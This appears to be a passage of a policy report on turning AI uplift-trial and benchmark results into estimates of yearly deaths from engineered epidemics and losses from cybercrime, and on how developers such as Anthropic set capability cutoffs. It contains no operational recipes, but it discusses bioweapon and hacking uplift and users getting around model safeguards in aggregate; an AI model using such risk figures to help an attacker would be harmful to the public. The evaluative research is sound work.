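No trial has found an effect like AI raising the share of graduates who could make the virus from 1% to 11%. Researchers would need about 90 people in each group, or 180 in total, for a 90% chance of detecting that difference, according to the formula used for Active Site's trial. Righetti's 100 participants would therefore be too few for a reliable answer, although he also assumes that another team replicates the result.

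### Six parameters

Righetti multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money for the equipment.
- L is the share of them who could make the virus in a working laboratory.
- O is the share of those who could also manage the practical side, such as getting materials and avoiding the police.
- R is the chance that such a person seriously tries in a given year.
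- E is the chance that an attack causes an epidemic.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

He estimates A, L, O and R separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, for science graduates and for everyone else.

The evidence is best for A and D. Degree statistics and wealth surveys show roughly how many people could afford equipment costing $10,000 to $100,000, and records of natural epidemics since 1600 give a distribution of deaths.

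Righetti had no public study of how often novices succeed in the laboratory. Some of the experts he interviewed thought even a biology PhD would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought most novices could succeed with online help. He settled on success rates of 20% for PhDs and 1% for graduates, after allowing for people who give up. He assumed that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the work doubles in length, so most of the graduates who would succeed today are among the few willing to work for more than six months. To make a large difference, an AI model would have to speed up the work of people who now quit after three to six months.

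For the practical side, Righetti used a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They succeeded in 45% of attempts overall, but in only 10 of the 48 cases (21%) where an individual sought a biological agent. He also took into account that people who can master the laboratory work are probably more capable than average, which avoids the mistake of treating related skills as independent.

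Estimates of how likely someone is to attempt an attack are mostly guesswork. One estimate, based on the number of past bioterrorists who might have chosen an epidemic virus, is about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. If such attempts were as common as publicly known American attempts to assassinate a president, the figure would be about 0.1. Public records may also miss most plots. They include about one incident involving the poison ricin every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

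Righetti estimates the chance of an epidemic by multiplying a 40% chance that any known virus design would work, a 50% chance that the attacker would identify it and an 80% chance that it would then spread. The result is 16%, which he rounds up to 20%.

### Reproducing the result

The table gives Righetti's central values. Where two values appear, the second applies once AI has produced both findings and nobody has added safeguards.

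| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Practical success (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million per year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable attackers per year (A × L × O × R) | 0.0059 → 0.0117 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0003 → 0.0104 |

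Without the AI model, the last row adds up to about 0.0077 capable attackers a year. If one attack in five causes an epidemic, the chance of an epidemic is 0.15% a year, which matches Righetti's figure. With the AI model, the total is 0.056 and the chance is 1.13%. Righetti's figure is lower, at 1.05%, because he ran simulations that drew each parameter from a range instead of multiplying the central values.

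| Righetti's results, with 90% ranges | Without the AI model | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Righetti's summary table mislabels row O as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". The parameter chapter defines O as the share who succeed, and only that definition fits all of Righetti's results. Both readings give a baseline close to 0.15%, with the share caught giving 0.17%. But reading O as the share caught would make about 230,000 people capable of an attack today, not 89,000, and would raise the chance with the AI model to 2.7%.

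The chapter is also inconsistent about the practical success rate for novices. Righetti writes that he raised it to 50%, but his tables use 26% or 33%. At 50%, the chance of an epidemic with the AI model would be about 2% a year.

### Why 0.15% of 2.5 million is not 2,000

Righetti's central estimate of deaths in an epidemic is 2.5 million, and 0.15% of that is 3,750. He reports 2,000 instead because that is the median of his simulations, the result that half of them exceed. The 2.5 million appears to be a mean, which a few very large epidemics pull upward. For example, if an epidemic is equally likely to kill 100,000, 1 million or 10 million people, the median is 1 million deaths but the mean is 3.7 million.

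Righetti's range for deaths is 100,000 to 10 million. Under a lognormal, the skewed distribution he generally uses, that range has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. Multiplying 0.15% by the median gives 1,500, which is much closer to his figure of 2,000 than the roughly 4,000 obtained from the mean.

This matters because expected harm is a mean. Very bad outcomes raise a mean in proportion to their size, even when they are unlikely, but they barely affect a median. If Righetti's simulated deaths also follow a lognormal distribution, their mean is about four times their median. Expected deaths would then be roughly 8,000 a year without the AI model and 58,000 with it, so the model would add about 50,000 a year instead of 12,000. The larger figure depends heavily on how likely the worst epidemics are, which nobody knows well. But a company that has set a limit on expected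 deaths should compare that limit with the mean.

Righetti values the 12,000 added deaths at about $100 billion a year and concludes that such a model would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths. That definition includes no probability, so it is unclear whether a 1% chance of a million deaths should count as 10,000 deaths. If it should, the 2,000 expected deaths without any new AI model would arguably be severe harm too.

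### How much of the increase a trial would show

The chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold in Righetti's calculation, but the trial result accounts for only part of that. Making his changes one at a time, with the central values, gives:

| Change, added to those above it | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
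| PhDs' success doubles and other people's rises to 1% | 0.68% |
| Graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.13% |

The trial would measure only the first change, so about two-thirds of the increase depends on judgments it would not test. Righetti assumes the other changes because a model that could teach graduates would probably help PhDs too, and because people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work. Both assumptions are reasonable, and leaving them out would probably understate the risk.

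The better attack plans do not appear in the table. Righetti expects them to raise the practical success rate, but he also expects people who succeed in the laboratory only because of AI to be less capable than those who can succeed without it. He assumes these two effects cancel, so O stays the same.

He also considers an AI model that helps experts design a virus comparable to the one behind COVID-19. Adding this ability raises the chance of an epidemic only to 1.3% a year, but it raises expected deaths to 52,000, because he assumes the resulting epidemics would be much deadlier.

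### From tolerable harm back to a cutoff

Koessler and colleagues would set capability thresholds by running the same calculation in reverse. A company or regulator would pick a tolerable number of added deaths a year, and the threshold would be the trial result that corresponds to that number.

Take the simplest case, in which AI improves only science graduates' laboratory success. One more percentage point means 200,000 more graduates who could make the virus. Of these, 26% could manage the practical side, 0.03 per million would try each year, and one attack in five would cause an epidemic:

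200,000 × 0.26 × 0.00000003 × 0.2 = 0.00031 epidemics per year

Righetti's headline figures imply about 1.33 million deaths per epidemic (2,000 ÷ 0.0015), so each percentage point adds about 420 expected deaths a year. If the limit were 1,000 added deaths, the cutoff would be 1,000 ÷ 420, or about 2.4 points. The cutoff is lower if the other parameters rise alongside graduates' success, in the proportions that Righetti assumes:

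| Tolerable added deaths per year | Cutoff if only graduates' success changes | Cutoff if the other parameters rise too |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 points | 0.13 points |
| 1,000 | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 5,000 | 12 points | 4.9 points |

Using mean deaths instead of medians would cut all of these to roughly a quarter. By the same method, Righetti's own 10-point trigger is about right for someone who would tolerate a median of roughly 12,000 added deaths a year. He picked it as an example of a worrying result and did not derive it from a limit on deaths.

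Trials are too small to detect gains at the stricter cutoffs. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3.4% would take about 640 people in each group, and a rise from 1% to 2.2% would take nearly 1,900. Active Site's trial had about 75 in each group. Its result was consistent with a gain of up to 6.9 points, which would mean between 2,900 and 7,800 added deaths a year in this calculation. The true figure would be lower because the trial's tasks were easier than making influenza from start to finish, but it could still exceed a limit of 1,000.

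A developer would still have to link the trial result to a score on a written test, which no trial has done. But the calculation is useful because it can help two people who disagree about a cutoff see whether they differ on how many deaths are tolerable or on a parameter, such as how many people would try.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Righetti had 11 people review his estimates in the spring of 2025. Six were specialists in fields such as biosecurity and terrorism, and five were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They read a draft of his reasoning, entered their own numbers into an interactive version of the calculation, and could then adjust the result if they thought it was wrong.

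| Median estimate | Epidemic per year, without → with the AI model | Expected deaths per year, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.05% | 2,000 → 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 |
| The six specialists | 0.2% → 0.6% | 5,000 → 7,000 |

By the reviewers' figures, the AI model adds 6,000 deaths a year. That is half of Righetti's estimate, so the same limit on deaths would allow a cutoff about twice as high. The specialists' figures imply only 2,000 added deaths a year, but they are hard to interpret because the chance of an epidemic triples while deaths rise by less than half. This can happen when the median answers to different questions come from different people.

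One cause of the gap is probably disagreement over how many people would try. Three reviewers objected to raising that number because of AI, and one called the increase too speculative. Without it, the calculated chance of an epidemic falls from 1.13% to 0.68%, close to the reviewers' 0.6%. The specialists also expected AI to enable far fewer people, about 350,000 in total compared with Righetti's 981,000.

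Individual reviewers disagreed much more than the medians suggest, and some of their 90% ranges did not overlap. The typical range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for deaths. Righetti attributes the width of his own ranges mainly to uncertainty about how many biology PhDs would try and how bad the worst epidemics would be. Experts in a separate survey were split on whether a known virus could cause an epidemic at all, with one group thinking it likely and the other unlikely.

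Better trials can narrow the estimate of laboratory success, and tests of DNA suppliers' checks can narrow part of the estimate for the practical side. Righetti does not expect research to greatly reduce the uncertainty about how many people would try, although governments may have private information. Because expected deaths rise in proportion to the number of people who try, this uncertainty limits how precise any cutoff can be.

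The reviewers broadly agreed with Righetti, but they had seen his numbers before giving their own, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. He accepted the risk of influencing them because he wanted better-informed answers.

### Asking for the risk directly

Researchers can also skip the six parameters and ask people how likely an epidemic would be if an AI model reached a certain level. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

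This estimate connects a test result to a probability of harm in one step, and it suggests the top team's score as a cutoff. But the experts did not have to explain the steps between the test result and the epidemic, so a developer that doubts the 1.5% has no reasoning to check.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert gave a slightly lower risk, 1.25%, if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza than if it got a top score on a written test. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but one would expect the first risk to be much higher, because a model that gives so many people this ability seems much more dangerous than one that does well on a test. Perhaps the experts took a top score as a sign of many other abilities, or gave a similar answer to anything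 that sounded alarming.

The experts' estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against users' attempts to get around safety training and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By that estimate, most of the added risk depends on what companies and governments do once a model reaches the threshold.

Most participants thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Many of the experts had therefore misjudged what AI could already do. This timing error does not by itself discredit the 1.5% estimate, because a developer can measure when a model reaches the score.

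### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

The institute's later survey included questions with answers that researchers could check. Before Active Site had its results, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete the three core laboratory tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the predictions with the outcome:

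| Median forecast of success | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, even though they know the work best. They may have forgotten how hard it was to learn, or pictured the supervised students they usually teach. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the ranking is weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject.

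The ranking also depends on which prediction one scores. Virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but their medians imply that AI would make success only 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Expected harm depends on both uplift and the starting level, so dropping virologists from such panels because of this result would be a mistake. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* considered subject experts the most valid source of such estimates, but a scarce one. They left open whether superforecasters can usefully judge uplift.

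Respondents to the same survey estimated the chance of a major outbreak caused by people in 2028, meaning one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%. When they answered, o3 had already matched the top virology team, a result the earlier panel had associated with a risk of 1.5%. The later estimates came from different people, and safeguards that companies had added may explain some of the gap. But if the earlier forecast had reliably predicted how a high test score affects the risk, the later one should probably have been higher.

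Forecasts based on what people can do in a laboratory were more consistent. Parry and colleagues asked what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial with newer models found higher success rates:

| Share of the AI group completing the core tasks | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the forecast risk would roughly double. The 1.3% risk forecast for a 50% success rate is also very close to the earlier panel's 1.25% for AI that enables half of non-experts to make influenza. This agreement is some reason to base cutoffs on trials instead of written tests, although both panels could be wrong.

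A regulator could also work backwards from these answers to a cutoff. If it would tolerate a risk of 0.5% a year, interpolating linearly between the first two rows gives a cutoff at a success rate of 15%, which is 10 points above the control group. An uplift of 10 points therefore adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk in this survey, compared with 0.9 in Righetti's calculation. The two are not directly comparable, because Righetti's trial is harder, his epidemics can be smaller and he considers only attackers acting alone. Still, the choice of method can evidently change the cutoff severalfold.

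Individual forecasts differed far more than the results of the two methods. The middle half of the forecasts of today's risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Forecasts from people in the top fifth at predicting the trial also varied widely, from 0.01% to about 0.7%. A cutoff based on the median would look reckless to some well-informed people and needlessly strict to others.

Learning the trial's result changed these views only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second time, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Many of them evidently thought that novices' laboratory skills in 2025 were a small part of the risk in 2028. Their forecasts for hypothetical trials also converged, but Parry and colleagues had shown them one another's answers as well as the result, so some of the agreement may reflect deference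 to the group rather than better information.

The forecasters expected too much of AI in the laboratory and too little on the virology test, so halving or doubling their estimates would fix one error and worsen the other. Their answers about how many people would attack and how far a virus would spread matter just as much to expected deaths, and no one can check them. Asking forecasters in advance how each possible trial result would change their estimate, as Parry and colleagues did, at least makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result.

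## From a hacking test to annual losses

The cost of hacking should be easier to estimate than the cost of a biological attack, because criminals break into computers every day, victims report some of their losses, and researchers can have an AI model attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. Murray and colleagues estimate the damage from each kind of attack, while Anterola and colleagues start with the world's total losses from cybercrime and estimate how much an AI model would add.

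### Six steps from a scenario to yearly damage

The first attempt was a pilot in March 2025. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, gave experts information from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and had them estimate probabilities from it. The pilot linked one test to one factor in an attack, and the team judged the approach promising but in need of improvement. By December the team had expanded it into a method with six steps:

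1. Choose attack scenarios, each with an actor, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into factors: how many actors there are, how often each attacks, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI.
4. Pick a test whose scores bear on each factor.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if an AI model reached a given score.
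6. Combine the answers into a range for yearly damage.

Murray and colleagues applied this to nine scenarios. In the one they worked out most fully, gangs of about ten people steal a small company's files, lock the originals and demand a ransom. Without AI, the baseline risk is:

10 gangs × 200 attacks per gang per year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million per success = $102 million a year

Most of the $0.8 million is the cost of recovering from the attack. The rest is ransom, assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000 each. Even these figures are uncertain. Estimates of the average ransom across companies of all sizes range from about $550,000 to $2.7 million depending on the source, and one large survey found that the average had halved in a year.

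A security specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews would catch mistakes, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is reassuring, but the team tested only one reviewer.

### What the experts had to imagine

The fifth step connects the test to harm. The team used Cybench, which has 40 puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 tasks based on real software flaws. They asked experts to suppose that a particular task was the hardest an AI model could solve more than nine times in ten. The experts then estimated, for example, how likely a gang with full access to that model would be to complete a particular step of the attack.

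The tests fit some factors poorly. To estimate whether victims would pay, the experts had to rely on Cybench, because its cryptography puzzles gave some indication of how well a gang could encrypt files. Murray and colleagues concede that neither test is ideal for this. The tests also don't cover deceiving people, which is the first step in several of the scenarios.

Nine of the 43 specialists the team approached agreed to take part. Each gave 50 best guesses, one for each of ten factors at five levels of ability, along with the lowest and highest plausible values and a level of confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and revised them. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently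 without taking it into account.

This was too much work to repeat for all nine scenarios. For the other eight, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security specialists with different backgrounds. The team also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human panel. Their probabilities were within 6% of the panel's on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the team multiplied the estimates together, the human panel's increase in total risk was far larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. Eight of the nine results therefore come from a method that produced a much smaller increase in risk than the human panel did in the only direct comparison.

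A Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this 100,000 times. Using one expert at a time avoids mixing a pessimist's estimates with an optimist's.

### How much uplift they found

AI models from late 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the estimate fell below the baseline. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But at least part of the apparent fall is an artifact of the method, because the experts also tended to give narrower, more even ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the most costly outcomes and lowered the average.

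The simulated experts made these estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first column is for AI that solves 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

| | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attacks per gang per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
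| Yearly damage | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The most likely damage with late-2025 AI, $103 million, can't be compared directly with the baseline of $102 million, because the team calculated them differently. The baseline multiplies a single best guess for each factor, while $103 million is the most common result of the simulation. A low value for any one factor lowers the whole product, so the most common result is well below the product of the best guesses. Multiplying the simulated experts' most likely value for each factor, as in the baseline, gives about $260 million for late-2025 AI and $590 million for AI that solves every task, or about 2.5 times and nearly 6 times the baseline.

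Murray and colleagues want the method to support claims such as 90% confidence that an AI model scoring above a certain level would cause more than $1 billion in damage a year. The ransomware estimates are too uncertain for that. The range of yearly damage for AI that fails most BountyBench tasks overlaps almost completely with the range for AI that solves them all, so this scenario alone gives little support for a cutoff between those levels. The scenario also covers only ten gangs, and the team has no total for all cybercrime to compare with a limit. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

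### Asking for the total directly

One critic of the method argues that it would be better to give security experts a full description of a new AI model and ask them how much damage it would do in a year. The experts could then account for effects that a chain of multiplications leaves out, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and mounting losses leading companies to spend more on defense. The critic also doubts that agreement on narrow questions means much. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the organizers combined the steps.

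The method's developers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about, and they cite older research in which breaking a question down produced better estimates. Experts who answer one broad question may also be picturing different attacks, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or interpret the question differently. Separate estimates let readers see which step adds the most risk and challenge the estimate for that step. But the developers accept that multiplying the answers may lose any accuracy gained from the narrow questions. They have not compared their method with asking experts for a direct estimate, though they hope to use direct estimates to find out where their models are unrealistic.

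The critic is right about the missing feedback. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although more people would probably try an attack that works more often. However, direct estimates, such as the biosecurity panel's figure of 1.5%, are hard to audit. Asking the same experts for both kinds of estimate would be an easy improvement. If the answers differed by a factor of ten, the experts could look for the reason before anyone used either number to set a cutoff.

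### Starting from the world's losses

Anterola and colleagues take their baseline from Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti, who estimated in early 2026 that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate draws on global security spending and on surveys of British businesses and American individuals, scaled up to the world. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were far lower, at $16.6 billion, but many victims never report.

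Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. For each type, they estimate how many extra attempts an AI model would cause, how often those attempts would succeed and how much each success would cost. They use Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, as their example and assume that anyone could use it.

| Type of attack | Baseline harm per year | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm per year |
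|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | $40 billion | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | $85 billion | 15% | 20% | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, small companies | $55 billion | 10% | 30% | $8.3 billion |
| Ransomware and network takeover, large companies | $100 billion | 10% | 60% | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft, large companies | $50 billion | 10% | 60% | $6.0 billion |
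| Four types of elite attack | $90 billion | 2–5% | 1% or less | $0.2 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

For ransomware against large companies, for example, the estimate assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10% more, or 5,000, with the AI model. If 60% of those additional attempts succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added losses are $12 billion a year.

Only the two 60% figures come from a test. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed every step in six of ten attempts. The other inputs in the table are the authors' own judgments, which they call illustrative and want to replace with expert estimates and incident data.

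### How little depends on the score

The same calculation gives a total for any score on the network test:

| Full attacks completed | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | $49.9 billion |
| 2 of 10 (OpenAI's GPT-5.5) | $55.9 billion |
| 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview) | $67.9 billion |

Anterola and colleagues assume that an AI model has the same effect on phishing, fraud and other low-skill crime whatever it scores on the test, so even a model that never completes the attack adds nearly $50 billion a year to estimated losses. If the limit were $1 billion a year, a model with any score would exceed it, and the calculation could not support a cutoff anywhere on this test. But an old AI model that fails the test would probably also be less useful for fraud. To account for that, a developer would need a separate test of how well an AI model helps people deceive others. Jackson and colleagues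 have outlined a way to break phishing risk into measurable variables, which could be a starting point.

The score is also uncertain. Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, which would put the total between $58 billion and $76 billion. A simulated network may also be easier to attack than a real one. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate by multiplying the chances of success at each step, using ransomware figures from Murray and colleagues, and got 8.4%, about a seventh of the test result. They did not use this estimate in the total, and they treat the gap as an open question.

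A bigger problem is that the values for the ten types of attack were chosen to make the baselines add up to $500 billion, so lowering one value would require raising another. The table also treats the full $500 billion as damage from successful attacks, although part of it is money that organizations spend on defense.

The $155 billion that Anterola and colleagues assign to ransomware and similar takeovers of company networks looks too high. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that victims worldwide paid $813 million in ransoms in 2024. In their small-company scenario, total damage is about five times the ransom. At that ratio, worldwide damage from ransomware would be around $4 billion. Some payments go unrecorded, and large companies may lose more for every dollar of ransom, but these seem unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 40 times. If attacks on large companies cost much less than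 the figures in the table, the part of the added harm that depends on the test score would be smaller too.

Applying the higher success rates only to the extra attempts makes the total too low, because existing criminals would use the AI model too. If the existing attempts in the first six rows also succeeded at the higher rates, they would add $96.5 billion, and the total would rise to about $164 billion. The number of extra attempts could also be too low. If automated attacks doubled the number of phishing attempts instead of adding 20%, phishing alone would add $96 billion.

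### Why release conditions change the harm

An AI model can only help criminals who can use it. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has full access to its abilities, because people still find ways around the safeguards on leading AI models. They suggest multiplying by the chance of getting access once safeguards improve. Anterola and colleagues already do something similar. For each way of releasing an AI model, they estimate attackers' effective exposure to it, with unrestricted public access set at 100%:

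| Release condition | Exposure | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that anyone can download | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 45–60% | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted customers only | 0.1–9% | $0.3 billion |
| Use inside the company only | about 0% | under $0.01 billion |

The AI model and its test score are the same in every row, but the highest estimate for use outside the company is more than 400 times the lowest. Downloadable weights have the highest estimated exposure because users can copy them, retrain them and remove their safeguards. For vetted access, Anterola and colleagues estimate exposure at 0.1% for low-skill criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and 9% for states, whose agents could pose as legitimate customers.

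To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to limit exposure to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5% of public access. That limit rises to about 7% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and falls to 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion. If existing criminals benefit too, as in the $164 billion estimate, the limit is 0.6%.

Anterola and colleagues break exposure down into parts:

exposure = access × ability left × volume × chance of going unnoticed + leaks

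In an invented example, 10% of criminals get accounts, filters leave them half of the AI model's useful abilities, usage limits allow 60% of the attempts they would otherwise make, and monitoring misses 40% of those. Multiplying these gives 1.2%. If stolen copies and hacked accounts add 0.3%, the total is 1.5%, which just meets the limit even though no single safeguard is especially strong. The real exposure would be higher if criminals who can fool an identity check are also good at avoiding filters and monitoring.

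The exposure figures in the table are guesses without a cited source. Under the central baseline, estimated annual losses with vetted access are below $1 billion, but only by a factor of about three. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, using evidence such as how often false identities pass and how often users get around filters. They do not claim that any existing safeguards meet this target.

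If exposure matters this much, a cutoff that ignores release conditions will be wrong for many AI models. A score that is tolerable for a model with a few hundred vetted users could be too high for one that anyone can download. A developer could set a separate cutoff for each release condition, or set one cutoff and state how far exposure must fall once a model passes it.

### Gross harm and net harm

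The $67.9 billion is gross harm. It includes the damage from extra attacks but does not subtract any benefit to defenders, who can use the same AI models to find flaws before criminals do, write fixes and spot intrusions. Murray and colleagues also leave out defensive AI, reasoning that attackers probably adopt new tools faster.

Anterola and colleagues tested how much this matters by letting defensive AI cancel part of the added harm from low-skill attacks, which make up about 73% of the total. They believe defensive AI is most mature against these attacks, but they cite no measurement.

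| Added low-skill harm that defensive AI prevents | Total added harm per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| 100% | $18.3 billion |

Every figure is still far above $1 billion. But in this test, defensive AI stops only attacks that AI caused, although better defenses would also stop ordinary attacks. If defensive AI prevented 14% of the existing $500 billion in damage, it would save $70 billion, and the AI model would reduce cybercrime overall. Nobody has shown that it would save that much, but an estimate that leaves out this possibility can't show that public access would make society worse off, only that it would help criminals.

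Release conditions affect the benefits too. Vetted access could let many defenders use the AI model while keeping most criminals out, so it might reduce net harm more than the gross figures suggest. Small organizations without security staff would gain less, because they might not apply for access or know how to use the model.

### A yearly total and a single disaster

The $1 billion limit is SB 53's figure for a single incident, which Anterola and colleagues use only as a rough reference point for a yearly total. It is extremely strict as a yearly limit, because any product that increased cybercrime by more than 0.2% of their baseline would exceed it. Their main conclusion, that public access to Mythos Preview would exceed the limit, therefore holds across the whole range of baselines. At the lowest baseline, the added harm would still be $13.6 billion.

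By their figures, public access looks far less dangerous when judged by the risk of a single very costly attack. Only two of the ten types of attack cost more than $1 billion per success: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and compromise on a national scale, at $10 billion. For these, the AI model adds about 0.0026 successful attacks a year, or one every 380 years. However, this result depends on guesses that AI would increase such attempts by only 2% and that at most one in 500 of the extra attempts would succeed. The baseline is also hard to believe, since it implies about seven successful attacks a year that each cost $3 billion or more. A regulator concerned mainly with disasters would need much better evidence about these two types of attack, which contribute almost nothing to the $67.9 billion.

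## How developers chose their published cutoffs, and the criticism

Estimates of deaths and losses have such wide ranges that they rarely give a reason to choose one cutoff over another, but developers have still had to choose. Anthropic was unusually explicit in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which named a level of uplift that would add significant biological risk and a lower level that would keep the risk acceptable.

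### Anthropic's planning trial

The numbers applied to a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric that covered the key steps.

Anthropic wrote that uplift of at least 5 times, or "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk, while uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk at acceptable levels. These were the results:

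| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was acceptable under the stated rule, but Anthropic decided it was too close to the cutoff to rule out the danger and added its stricter safeguards.

The upper cutoff makes little sense with these scores. Five times the control group's 25% is 125%, and Ho and Berg point out that this could work only if scores can exceed 100%, which Anthropic did not specify. The alternative cutoff of 0.8 could mean a gain of 80 percentage points, which would require the group with AI to score 105%. It could also mean a score of 80%, which a model could reach, but that is only 3.2 times the control group's score. In that case, the two versions of the upper cutoff agree only when the control group scores 16%, so Anthropic may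 have expected its control group to do worse.

The lower cutoff also depends heavily on the control group. The table keeps Opus 4's score at 63% and changes only the control score:

| Control score | Score needed for 2.8 times | Score needed for 5 times | Opus 4's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 45% | 80% | 3.9 |
| 20% | 56% | 100% | 3.2 |
| 22.5% | 63% | 113% | 2.8 |
| 25% (actual) | 70% | 125% | 2.5 |
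| 30% | 84% | 150% | 2.1 |

If the control group had averaged 20%, five points lower than it did, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio well above 2.8. A difference that size could easily happen by chance in a group this small. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way for both scores. If that margin is the spread between individuals, and each group had eight people, the 95% range for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7. If it is the uncertainty in the average, the range is wider. Either way, the trial could not establish whether Opus 4's ratio was above or below 2.8.

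For Sonnet 4, the first of those calculations gives a range of about 1.1 to 2.5, entirely below the cutoff. However, Anthropic tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released.

The ratio compares average rubric scores, not numbers of workable plans. Every participant made critical errors, with or without AI, so there may have been no workable plans. If none of ten people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, so a trial that counted only workable plans would have needed many more people. Average scores let Anthropic measure a difference between small groups, but they are less closely connected to harm than a count of workable plans.

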